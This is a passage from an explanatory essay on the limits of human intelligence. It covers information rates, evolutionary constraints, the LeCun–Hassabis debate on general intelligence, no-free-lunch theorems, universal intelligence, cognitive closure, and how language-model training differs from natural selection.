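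Zheng and Meister would presumably answer that these adjustments don't count. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain implants, explains that the 10 bits include only distinctions that change the outcome of a task. But if the task is to stay on your feet, a correction that prevents a fall does change the outcome. Zheng and Meister cite laboratory tests of arm movements that gave 10 to 12 bits per second, but those tests measured how quickly and accurately people reached a target and left out the corrections they made along the way.

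Ten bits per second is a reasonable estimate for deliberate thought and action, but not for everything the brain controls. Zheng and Meister predict that someone with a brain implant would still communicate at about that rate, because thinking is the slow part. Elon Musk has promoted such implants as a way for people to communicate faster with computers. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, like Zheng and Meister, is doubtful, and told Scientific American that neural engineering may never get round the limit. Neither prediction applies to a computer that doesn't think with a brain. Programs that play the video game StarCraft against people already have to be slowed down to make the contest fair.

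### A lifetime of learning and the channel between minds

The slow rate also limits how much anyone can learn. A person who took in 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping, would acquire about 30 billion bits, or less than 4 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister compare this with the brain's storage capacity, which they put at about 50 terabytes at most, assuming about 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons) and about 5 bits for the strength of each. If these figures are even roughly right, a lifetime of learning fills only a small fraction of that capacity.

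People might absorb much more than this without noticing. Zheng and Meister respond with the example of kittens raised seeing only vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. The lines they saw spanned about 40 degrees of orientation instead of the usual 180, and learning this takes only log₂(180 ÷ 40) ≈ 2 bits. A lasting change in the brain can therefore require very little information, but other unconscious learning, such as learning to ride a bicycle or recognise hundreds of faces, may require far more.

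Knowledge also passes slowly from one person to another. According to *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025), speech carries about 39 bits per second if you count its sounds, but only about 13 if you count its words. At 13 bits per second, someone would have to talk for 77 years without a break to pass on the century of learning described above. A fast home internet connection could transfer that much data in about half a minute.

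Direct links between brains have so far been much worse than talking. In a 2014 experiment, described in *Conscious Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans Using Non-Invasive Technologies*, researchers recorded brain signals from a person in India and used magnetic pulses to convey the word "hola" to a person in France. The word took 20 bits to encode, and the researchers sent it seven times to guard against errors.

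### Why selection stops short

Some improvements to the brain look easy, so it is surprising that people don't already have them. Researchers have given mice better memories by increasing one kind of receptor in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, yet no natural population is known to have this change. One likely reason is that abilities have drawbacks, and increasing an ability beyond some point does more harm than good.

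Concentration, for example, can last too long as well as end too soon. If someone picking berries gets 10 in the first minute at a bush, 6 in the second, 3 in the third and 1 in the fourth, and the walk to the next bush takes two minutes, then leaving after one minute gives 10 berries every three minutes, or 3.3 a minute. Leaving after two minutes gives 4 a minute, after three 3.8, and after four 3.3 again. A drug that improved concentration, and so made people stay longer, would help those who leave too early and hinder those who already leave at the right time.

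Mental work also requires people to decide when to give up on an approach and try another. Drugs that lengthen concentration seem to help some people and not others. Randall, Shneerson and File (2005) found that modafinil, which keeps people awake and alert, improved performance only among participants with lower IQs. In another experiment, amphetamine helped people who had done badly on a word puzzle but impaired those who had done well.

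Improving one ability can also damage another if both use the same resources. Suppose two abilities share 100 units of brain tissue, and each is worth the square root of the tissue it gets. An even split gives 7.1 + 7.1 = 14.2. Moving 20 units from the second to the first gives 8.4 + 5.5 = 13.9, because the second loses more than the first gains. Once selection has reached the best split, a shift in either direction lowers the total value.

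The psychologist Alexander Luria studied a Russian man, Solomon Shereshevskii, for years and found no clear limits to his memory. Shereshevskii complained that he was bad at remembering faces, because he noticed every change of expression and saw a different face each time. This suggests that forgetting details helps people to generalise, though one unusual case can't show that his better memory caused the problem.

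The correlations behind the g factor don't rule out such trade-offs, though they seem to count against them. In the example of the four cars, an owner with a large budget can have both better brakes and a better engine than other owners, even though each pound spent on the brakes can't be spent on the engine.

### When a designer can do better

Bostrom and Sandberg turn this reasoning into a test for proposed improvements to human beings. They ask why people haven't already evolved a change if it would be an improvement. If nobody can answer, the change probably has a hidden drawback. They describe three kinds of answer that would make the improvement more believable.

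The conditions that limited the size of the human brain may have changed. A brain that used more energy would have put our ancestors at risk of starvation, but most people in rich countries could easily eat a little more. Caesarean sections have also made a large head less dangerous to mother and child.

People may also want something that selection didn't favour. Contraception is the clearest case, because many people use it to have fewer children. A talent for mathematics might be worth having even if it never helped anyone to raise a family.

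Finally, selection may have had no way to produce the improvement. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, give the example of silicon chips, which no organism could grow. In other cases selection gets stuck at a local optimum. People might be better off without an appendix, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so selection can't remove it step by step. Selection may also have had too little time. A variant that increases reproduction by 0.1 per cent needs about 9,200 generations to spread from one person in ten thousand to half the population. At 25 years per generation, that is 230,000 years, most of the time our species has existed.

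Bostrom and Sandberg designed the test for drugs and genetic changes, but a machine can pass it more easily. A computer doesn't have to find food, and its size isn't limited by the width of a mother's pelvis. Its designers choose its purpose, and they can build it from materials that no animal can make.

Bostrom and colleagues warn that pointing to new materials isn't enough if selection could have achieved the same effect in another way. For example, selection could have given people more computing power by making their brains larger. But the demands of food and childbirth may explain why the brain stopped growing, and neither applies to a machine. Such an explanation removes one reason to expect failure, though it doesn't show that anyone knows how to build the machine.

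### What differences between people show about a ceiling

Human ability is probably not close to a limit set by the laws of physics, because people with similar brains perform at very different levels. In a Finnish study, 168,000 volunteers typed 51 words a minute on average, but a small fraction typed 120 or more. Zheng and Meister calculated that the average typist produces about 4 bits per second. Much of the difference between typists must come from practice, but the fast ones have the same kind of brain and run it on about the same amount of energy.

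Bostrom and colleagues put the correlation between brain size and general ability at about 0.4, which means that brain size accounts for only about 16 per cent (0.4²) of the variation in ability. People with brains of similar size can therefore differ a great deal in ability.

Record holders show only the least that a human brain can achieve at its best, because billions of people have never tried to memorise a pack of cards and better techniques may still turn up. If harmful mutations cause some of the differences in intelligence, even the ablest people alive may be well below the limit for a human brain. In the earlier example of mutation and selection, nobody came close to having no harmful mutations. Someone with none might be far more able than anyone who has ever lived. But the evidence about mutations is mixed, and their effects might not simply add up so far outside the normal range.

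IQ scores can't show how close people come to the maximum possible intelligence, because they only rank people against one another. A score of 160 means that someone did better than nearly everyone else. Still, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the most capable people born so far were as capable as anything could be.

### How limits shape human intelligence

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), the cognitive scientist Griffiths argues that people think the way they do because they have little time, little computing power and no way to copy what they know into another person's brain.

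People have limited time, so they must learn from few examples. Even the longest life provides less than a million hours of experience, and someone who needed to see thousands of tigers before recognising one would not survive. People can learn from so little because they start with inductive biases, which are all the influences on a learner's conclusions other than the data. Natural selection supplied some of these biases, so Griffiths compares evolution to the training a computer model gets before it starts on a particular task.

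Machines can have far more data than people. Griffiths notes that the language model GPT-3 drew on more than 400 billion tokens of text, as many words as someone would speak in over 5,000 years of nonstop talking. Because tokens are often only parts of words, 4,000 years is closer. A person who heard speech during every waking hour until the age of 20 would hear about a billion words, less than 1 per cent as many.

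Limited computing power forces people to break problems into parts. A computer can solve any scrambled Rubik's cube in 20 moves or fewer, but its solutions have no pattern that a person could easily learn. The fastest human solvers use about 50 moves. They work towards intermediate goals, such as completing one side, and their methods fit into a short booklet.

Griffiths describes people as choosing how much to think. A person should keep thinking only while the expected improvement in the decision is worth more than the effort. If ten more minutes of comparing prices would save you £1 on average, and you value ten minutes at £3, it makes sense to buy now. Someone who stops at this point will sometimes make mistakes that a more careful person would avoid, but stopping can still be a sensible use of a limited brain.

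Because people cannot copy their knowledge directly, they need language, teaching and institutions. A scientist can build on the work of thousands of others only because they wrote down their results. Griffiths concludes that a machine without human limits might not need the habits that help people cope with them. It could learn slowly, plan all the way to its final goal, and share its knowledge by copying it.

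Griffiths is right that such a machine is possible for some problems, but any real computer also runs short of computing power, because the number of possible plans multiplies with every step. Even a Rubik's cube with four squares along each edge instead of three has about 7 × 10⁴⁵ arrangements, far too many to check one by one. So a machine that works on hard problems needs some way to ignore most of the possibilities, as people do, and dividing a problem into parts is one of the best ways known. Since Griffiths wrote, language models have become much better at hard problems by working through them in written steps. But they learned from human writing, so this doesn't prove that every intelligent machine would do the same.

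Griffiths also expects machines to resemble people more when they face similar conditions. His example is a space probe that has little power, can exchange only a few signals with Earth, and must act before instructions can arrive.

### Which limits would bind a machine?

Most of the limits described so far come from living tissue or from the way human lives go:

| | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
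| Power | About 20 watts, from food | As much as their owners can supply and cool |
| Signal speed | Up to about 100 metres per second | Up to the speed of light |
| Size | What fits through the pelvis at birth, plus later growth | What their owners can afford to build |
| Experience | Less than a million hours | Many copies can learn at once |
| Sharing knowledge | Mostly speech and writing | Exact copying between compatible machines |

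Other limits apply to every physical computer. No signal can travel faster than light. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that every communication channel also has a maximum rate at which it can reliably carry information. *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception* describes how psychologists later used his theory to measure human perception. An engineer can exceed the limit of one channel by adding more channels, but each takes up space and uses energy.

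Erasing a bit of information also takes a minimum amount of energy, called the Landauer limit, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The 2026 paper *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* uses a model to estimate that the brain computes at 79 per cent of the greatest possible efficiency, and that the best chips are about a billion times less efficient.

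The model's figure for the brain's minimum power, 2.37 watts, is hard to believe. It would mean erasing about 8 × 10²⁰ bits every second. With 100 trillion synapses, each active a few times a second, every signal at a synapse would have to erase more than a million bits. Zheng and Meister estimate that a nerve impulse carries about 2 bits. So brains probably have a lot of room for improvement too, though they still do a great deal with very little power.

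A machine that wastes most of its energy can still outperform a brain if it has enough electricity, but someone has to pay for the electricity and remove the heat. Memory is also a constraint, since a large model has to fit into the memory of the computers that run it, and moving data between memory and processor takes time and energy. These limits affect what a machine can do in practice at any given moment, but they are far looser than the limits on the brain because owners can add more chips.

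Finally, some limits apply to any learner with finite data. Suppose a sequence begins 2, 4, 8. The next number might be 16, if each number is double the last, or 14, if the differences are 2, 4, 6 and so on. No amount of computing power can show which rule is right. Any learner, person or machine, needs either another number or a bias towards one of the rules.

More data can be hard to get. People have written only so much text, and a model that has already learned from most of it gains little from reading it again. New facts about the world often take time to collect. To find out whether a drug prevents heart attacks over ten years, researchers have to follow patients for ten years, unless they find an earlier sign that predicts the result. Simulation can help if people understand a process well enough to imitate it. The Go program AlphaGo could practise for many human lifetimes because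 the rules of Go are completely known, but nobody understands the human body that well.

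## Is human intelligence general?

The biases that let people learn from little data suit some problems better than others. Human intelligence may therefore be narrower than it seems to people, who spend little time on tasks they can't do at all. Two leading AI researchers argued about this publicly in December 2025.

### LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he complained that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialised. He had said much the same in an earlier talk in Paris. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes the talk.

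His main example was chess. To find a good move, a player has to search a branching tree of possible continuations, and people are too slow and have too little memory to search much of it. "We suck," he said. He also mentioned Moravec's paradox, that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he wrote that a general system can, in theory, learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data, and that the human brain is approximately such a system. He also thought it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747.

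Neither man's use of chess is convincing. Losing to a computer shows that people play at a low level, but generality depends on how many kinds of task someone can do. Suppose one athlete scores 30 out of 100 in each of fifty sports, and another scores 100 in archery and 0 in everything else. The first is more general but would lose to the second at archery. Inventing chess took many people several centuries, so it is better evidence of what people can achieve together than of what one brain can do.

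### The case for specialisation

LeCun and three co-authors made the argument at greater length two months later, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They consider two reasons for calling people general. The first is that an educated adult can do many different things, such as plan a journey, walk over rough ground and think about abstract questions. The second is that humanity as a whole can produce a specialist in almost anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They think both reasons are circular, because both take their standard of generality from the tasks people do, so people are bound to meet it.

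Their example of how this misleads us is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history. He is good at chess compared with other people, but it isn't difficult to write a program that plays much better. They conclude that playing chess at Carlsen's level is not a hard problem, and that he seems brilliant only because humans are bad at it. They also argue that human intelligence seems general to us because we can't perceive our own blind spots.

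The charge of circularity is partly fair. Intelligence tests, for example, contain only tasks that people can do, so they can't show how much lies outside human ability. But people know about many of their blind spots. They can't find their way by echoes as bats do, or factor a number with hundreds of digits in their heads, and they have built sonar and computers to help. There may be other blind spots that nobody has noticed, but we can't tell from that how large they are.

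Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to give up artificial general intelligence as a goal and aim for what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system with this kind of intelligence could learn to outdo people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks they can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns something new, because nobody could test an endless list of possible skills. They leave open what makes a task useful.

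A machine that met this goal would have more general intelligence than any person, so Goldfeder and colleagues object to the word "general" more than to generality. The substantive disagreement is about how to build such a machine. They expect specialized systems to do better, and say that the AI that folds our proteins should not also fold our laundry.

One argument from Goldfeder and colleagues is that resources are finite. If a system divides 100 units of energy equally among ten tasks, each gets 10, and as the number of tasks grows, each share approaches zero. This argument is not decisive, because what is learned for one task can help with another. Someone who has learned to read does not have to learn again for history, cooking and law. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning related tasks together can help, but warn that learning conflicting ones together can do harm. How much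 specialisation is worthwhile therefore depends on how much the tasks have in common. Their other argument is a mathematical theorem that seems to settle the matter in advance.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Under the no-free-lunch theorem, all learning methods do equally well on average over all possible problems. When every question has two possible answers, any learner will on average be right about exactly half of the cases it has not yet seen. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) reviews this result, which Wolpert first proved in the 1990s, and a similar one about methods of searching for the best solution.

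The smallest interesting example has three points in a row, x, y and z, each with the value 0 or 1. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to assign the values, and each is a different function. A learner sees the values at x and y and has to predict the value at z. One learner always predicts that z has the same value as y, and another always predicts the opposite.

| x | y | z | "Same as y" | "Opposite of y" |
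|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |

Both learners are right in four of the eight cases, and no learner could do better. Whatever the values at x and y, exactly two functions fit them, one with a 0 at z and one with a 1, so any prediction for z is right for only one of the two.

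Now suppose that in the real world the value changes at most once along the row, so that 010 and 101 never occur. Even this little structure makes the first learner better than the second, because the first is right about four of the six remaining functions and the second is right about only two.

The search order also begins to matter. Someone who is looking for a 1 and can check two points will succeed for five of the six functions by checking x and then z, but for only four by checking x and then y. With all eight functions, both orders succeed for six.

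In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint give the necessary and sufficient condition for all search methods to do equally well on a set of equally likely functions. For every function in the set, the set must also contain every function you can make by shuffling its values among the points. The set of six doesn't meet this condition because it contains 001 but not 010. Igel and Toussaint argue that the problems people face in practice are unlikely to meet it.

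In *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, McDermott (2019) criticises one argument that the theorems don't apply to real problems, which is that very few of all possible sets of functions meet the theorems' condition. Counting sets proves little, because the problems people care about are not a random choice from all possible sets. But other researchers have shown directly that some common types of problem, such as finding the shortest tour of a list of cities, don't meet the condition.

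### Learning in a structured world

Real problems have structure that random ones lack. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) measures the structure in a set of data by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it, called its Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. But of all the strings of a given length, at most one in 1,024 can be produced by a program at least 11 bits shorter than the string itself. The no free lunch theorem's average over all possible problems is therefore almost entirely an average over noise, from which nobody could learn anything.

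Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether a learner built for one field would work in another. They turned tables of data on subjects such as advertisement clicks and airline delays into images, and gave them to neural networks designed to recognise pictures. The networks fitted the true answers better than random ones, although the images looked nothing like photographs. Language models also assigned higher probabilities to simple sequences of numbers, even before training. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a learner that can represent many patterns but is biased towards simple ones can do well in many fields. They point out that specialised programs for images and language have given way to a single type of network.

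This undermines Goldfeder and colleagues' use of the theorem. No learner can be good at every conceivable problem, but one learner may be good at a very wide range of problems that share some structure. LeCun himself helped describe such a range when, as McDermott recalls, he and Yoshua Bengio used the name "AI-set" for all the tasks that an intelligent agent should be able to learn. The theorem doesn't rule out a single learner that does well on the whole AI-set.

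Wolpert would add that a method does well only if it suits the particular structure the world has. He imagines two scientists who test several theories against new data. One adopts the theory that predicted best, and the other adopts the one that predicted worst. They would do equally well on average across all possible worlds, so our preference for the first scientist's method already assumes something about the world. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) similarly argues that there is no universal method for learning from data alone, because a learner also needs a model that supplies a bias.

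So people must have biases, as Hassabis accepted. The theorem doesn't show how narrow those biases are. They could be as broad as an innate preference for simple explanations, which would help almost everywhere, or as narrow as an innate fear of snakes. People probably have both kinds, since a general ability can exist alongside domain-specific mechanisms.

### A measure of universal intelligence

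The universal intelligence that Hassabis contrasted with the general kind has a mathematical definition. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind with him, published it with Marcus Hutter in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They begin with the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

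Here π is the agent, which could be a person, an animal or a program, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence. An environment, μ, is anything the agent can act on and get observations and rewards from, such as a game. E contains every environment that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) measures the agent's success in an environment as the total reward it can expect there. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits, and 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight given to V(π, μ), so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight.

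The weights strongly favour simple environments. An environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one of 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Getting just 1 per cent of the possible reward in the simpler environment therefore adds about ten times as much to the score as a perfect result in the more complex one. Legg and Hutter point out that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very low. Chess is a complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess. A simple program that records which actions brought rewards would score higher.

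Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. They argue that an intelligent agent should expect simple environments, so they give more weight to its performance in them. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their emphasis on making decisions in many environments but rejects their use of Occam's razor. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. Legg and Hutter expect the difference between reasonable languages to be small, but a gap of only 10 bits in measured complexity changes a weight by a factor of 1,024.

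Nobody can calculate a person's score, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Legg and Hutter expect that people would do well in extremely simple environments, but they are unsure about more complex ones, since much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human senses. They suggest that some learning programs might score higher than people. AIXI, an ideal agent that weighs every possible environment and future, has the highest possible score, but no real computer could run it. LeCun is therefore right that people are not universally intelligent in this sense, but no machine could be perfectly so either.

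### What a person could compute with unlimited paper

Hassabis's defence of human generality relies on a different idea, Turing completeness. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one at a time, following a fixed table of rules. Some of these machines are universal, meaning they can imitate any other machine whose rules are written on the tape. A system is Turing complete if, given unlimited time and memory, it can carry out any computation that a machine of this kind can.

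A person with a pencil and endless paper and patience can follow any table of rules, so in this sense people are Turing complete. Turing modelled his machine on a human clerk doing sums. A brain without these aids is not Turing complete because its memory is finite, but the same is true of any real computer.

In practice, this means little without enough time and paper. A chip can carry out a billion simple steps in a second, which would take a clerk about 32 years at one step a second without sleep. A person could in principle beat Carlsen by working through a chess program by hand, but the opening alone would take longer than a human lifetime.

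Turing completeness is also too common to be a mark of intelligence. An old home computer with unlimited memory would have it, and so would some games made only of coloured squares and a few rules for changing them. None of these can solve a problem until somebody supplies the right program. A person with general intelligence can often find a method without being given it, which is much harder than following one. Trying all of the roughly 10³⁰ possible 100-bit programs, at a billion per second, would take a computer about 40 trillion years.

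Read literally, Hassabis's claim about learning is too strong. For any computer program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, there is a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of what the program predicts. The program gets every digit of that sequence wrong, however much data it is given. Yet the sequence is computable, because another program can produce it by running the first and reversing its predictions. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind in 1963. If the brain works like a program, there are computable patterns that a person could never learn from examples, though someone might still explain the rule to them.

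Goldfeder and colleagues' main reply to Hassabis is that even if brains are approximately Turing complete, people have finite time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible functions. The same is true of every machine. The shortest description of a typical function of 300 yes-or-no inputs is about 2³⁰⁰ bits long, which exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. It would be fairer to compare people's abilities with the problems that some machine could learn to solve, but nobody knows what share of those problems people can solve.

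### General within a human range

François Chollet, an AI researcher, takes a position between LeCun and Hassabis in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who are good at running tend to be good at swimming and climbing too, so it makes sense to speak of general fitness. Human bodies evolved mainly on the African savanna, but people have used them to climb Everest and swim the English Channel. Yet the fittest person alive could not survive on Venus or in open space. Chollet thinks the mind's abilities likewise extend far beyond the tasks that shaped it but cover only a small part of what is possible.

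His best evidence is that people do well on some problems and badly on others that are mathematically similar. People are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They also do well at navigation and packing puzzles in two dimensions, less well in three, and very badly in four. Favouring two dimensions makes sense for an animal that moves around on the ground, but not for a fully general problem solver.

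Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. The definition accounts for what the system already knew, how much it practised, and how different the new tasks are from those it practised. Suppose two beginners with the same background reach the same standard at chess, one after 200 games and the other after 2,000. They now have equal skill, but the first has shown more intelligence.

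High skill can therefore be poor evidence of intelligence. OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, beat the best human players after practising for the equivalent of 45,000 years. When the public could play against it, people who were not champions took only days to find strategies that beat it reliably. It was far more skilled than they were but could not adapt to their new strategies.

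On this view, how general people are depends on the range of tasks considered. Chollet recommends testing machines on the human range, because it is the only one we know how to assess, and he rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to do without a human standard. Goldfeder and colleagues like his emphasis on learning but mistakenly call it a contradiction to describe human intelligence as general "in a limited sense". A general hospital is also general in a limited sense, since it treats many kinds of illness but not every kind, and does only medical work.

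Turning the definition into a test is harder. Chollet designed ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that such a test may measure a talent for one class of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence.

### Could some truths be beyond us?

Some philosophers think there are facts about the world that people could never understand, however long they tried. Colin McGinn calls this cognitive closure. A mind is closed to something if it cannot form the concepts needed to understand it, as a dog's mind is closed to prime numbers.

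McGinn's main example is how the brain produces consciousness. He thinks people understand things by breaking them into parts and finding the laws by which the parts combine. This works for chemistry and geometry, but in his view conscious experience is not made of brain parts in that way. The true explanation might be natural, and even simple for another kind of mind, but people could not grasp it.

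The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people can hope to solve, from mysteries, which they can't. He argues that people do science with a particular biological faculty. Like any organ, it must be good at some things and bad at others, so he regards it as a truism that it has limits. Steven Pinker argues that natural selection doesn't favor abilities that use up resources without bringing any benefit. Our ancestors didn't need to understand the universe, so in his view we shouldn't expect our minds to be able to.

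Pinker's argument would also have ruled out much of what people now know. People understand a good deal about electrons, although understanding them never helped anyone on the savanna to raise children. Darwin, disagreeing with Wallace, recognised that a brain that selection built for some purposes can serve many others. Some optimists make the opposite mistake of arguing that the world must be intelligible to human minds because those minds evolved in it. Our ancestors could survive by understanding only the small part of the world that affected them.

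The physicist David Deutsch goes further than these optimists in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people universal explainers, who can understand anything that can be explained. He argues that if a superior being had an explanation we couldn't follow, the obstacle could only be a lack of speed or memory, because all computers can do the same computations. He adds that we can build machines to supply more of both. He thinks believing in things beyond all human explanation is no better than believing in the supernatural.

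Deutsch's argument doesn't show that people can understand everything they can compute. If an alien's reasoning about consciousness could be written out as a program, a person could work through it with pencil and paper and reach the alien's conclusion, but might not understand it. Deutsch needs to show that people can always turn such a computation into an explanation they understand. The past successes of science are encouraging, but they can't prove that this is always possible.

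### Tools and other people

In *The end of science*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) reply to McGinn and Chomsky that it makes little sense to ask what an unaided brain can understand. Nobody can see ultraviolet light or hear ultrasound, but instruments turn both into something people can perceive. Writing extends memory, and mathematics and computers let scientists model the climate, which nobody could do in their head. People also divide the work. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of how researchers discovered the Higgs boson, but physicists collectively do.

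In one thought experiment, alien scientists visit Earth 40,000 years ago. They might have reported that humans, having evolved among medium-sized objects moving at low speeds, would never understand curved space or quantum physics. Human brains have changed little since then, but people have worked out the physics of both. The aliens would have been wrong because they studied the brain and ignored what people might later add to it.

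Boudry and colleagues suggest that the difference between humans and other animals may be like the difference between a universal computer, which can take on new tasks without being redesigned, and an adding machine, which can only add. If so, the comparison with dogs is misleading, because dogs can't extend their minds with writing or mathematics. This is only an analogy, though. Chollet accepts that tools and groups make people more general, but he thinks the gain comes in small steps and never makes them universal.

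To show that consciousness will always be a mystery, McGinn would have to know that no combination of tools, concepts and collaborators could ever help. Boudry and colleagues point out that this would take a great deal of knowledge about consciousness, which he says we can't have. They are right that his confidence is unjustified, but they don't show, or claim to show, that people can understand everything. Vlerick (2017) likewise accepted in an earlier paper, *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, that biology constrains science, but denied that cognitive closure follows.

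Boudry and colleagues think that if science does reach a limit, progress will slow down rather than stop. They expect each advance to take more people, money and time than the last, without progress ever becoming impossible. This seems more likely than a sudden stop, though advances could still become so difficult that nobody manages to make them.

### Discovering, checking and understanding

Boudry and colleagues distinguish failing to find an accurate theory from failing to grasp one intuitively, two failures that both sides often treat as one. Mathematicians can calculate that a four-dimensional cube has 16 corners and 32 edges, but they probably can't picture one the way they picture an ordinary cube. Physicists use quantum mechanics to make extremely accurate predictions, although many find it hard to make sense of. McGinn's bewilderment about consciousness is therefore weak evidence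 that people will never have a correct theory of it.

People can also check answers, which is often easier than finding them. Most people would struggle to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051, but someone told that the numbers are 83 and 97 can check this with a pencil in a minute. People can therefore know and use many results they would never have discovered themselves.

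People can discover and verify a result without understanding why it is true. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring countries match. They used a computer to check well over a thousand cases, and mathematicians later verified the whole proof by computer. Many mathematicians, however, wanted a proof that would show them why the result is true.

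The opposite can also happen. A child can understand the rules of chess and check whether a move is legal, but even Carlsen can't always find the best move. Nobody has discovered whether White can always win with perfect play. LeCun's example therefore shows a limit on discovery in a game whose rules people invented and understand.

Tools and collaboration extend discovery and checking more easily than understanding. Faster computers can discover and check more, but understanding usually has to happen in someone's head, where working memory holds only a few items. Better concepts help by packing more into each item. Boudry and colleagues describe how physicists develop a feel for quantum mechanics by comparing it with waves and other familiar things, until they can often sense that a result is wrong before they calculate it. But a theory could be too complicated for this to work. A community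 might then be able to use and check the theory without any member seeing how it all fits together. Boudry and colleagues would still say that the community understands it. Someone who thinks understanding requires an individual mind would disagree, even if they agreed about what the community can do.

Some limits on what people can prove have nothing to do with evolution. Nearly all long strings of digits are random, in the sense that no program much shorter than the string can produce them. But as Goldblum and colleagues note, citing a 1974 result by Gregory Chaitin, no one can verify that a string's complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it, is large. Infinitely many strings are random, but any given set of consistent axioms can prove this of only finitely many. A machine that reasoned from the same axioms would face the same limit.

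### In what sense are people general?

People are general in the ordinary sense that they can learn many kinds of task, including ones that none of their ancestors faced. LeCun and his co-authors acknowledge that people can quickly learn a wide range of incredible things. This is true of individuals as well as of humanity, though to different degrees. One person may learn to cook, drive, speak a second language and do accounts, but nobody masters every profession, so no human would be general if that required expertise in everything. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes an argument that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than today's language models provide.

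People are also general in Turing's sense, if they have enough paper, enough time and a method that somebody has already worked out. This generality matters less for any single person than Hassabis suggests, but it matters a good deal for a civilisation that can build computers to carry out the steps.

Human intelligence is not universal. People learn some things far more easily than others because of how their ancestors lived, and there are computable patterns they could not learn from examples alone. It is an open question whether there are also explanations that people could never grasp with any amount of help, and neither McGinn's argument nor Deutsch's is good enough to settle it.

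LeCun and Hassabis could agree on nearly all of this and still disagree about how much people are missing. If people can already handle most learnable and useful problems with their tools, "general" describes human intelligence well, but if there are vast numbers of useful problems that people haven't thought of, LeCun's "specialised" is closer. Machines would provide evidence for LeCun's view if they solved problems that no person would have posed, but not by beating people at chess.

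## How do minds made by training differ from minds made by natural selection?

Language models have no ancestors whose way of life could have shaped what they learn easily, so their strengths and weaknesses must have another source. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) argues that the companies developing these models are building something like ghosts rather than artificial animals, because the models are imperfect replicas of the documents people have written. Ghosts are usually of people, so on this comparison a language model could differ greatly from an animal and still think in some human ways.

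### How training works

A language model begins as a network whose billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, are set at random. A computer feeds it a passage of human writing, and the network gives a probability for each word that might come next. If it gives the actual next word a probability of 1/4, its error is −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits. With a probability of 1/2, the error would be 1 bit. The computer works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, changes all the weights accordingly, and moves on to more text.

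Developers call this stage pretraining. Afterwards they train the model on examples of good answers, and then on tasks such as mathematics problems, changing the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

Natural selection has much less information to work with than training does. Mutations are random, and an animal's whole life yields one result, the number of its offspring, which depends on thousands of traits and a lot of luck. Training a language model yields an error for every word and a direction of improvement for every weight. Selection made up for this by testing a huge number of animals, which Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, describes as quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years.

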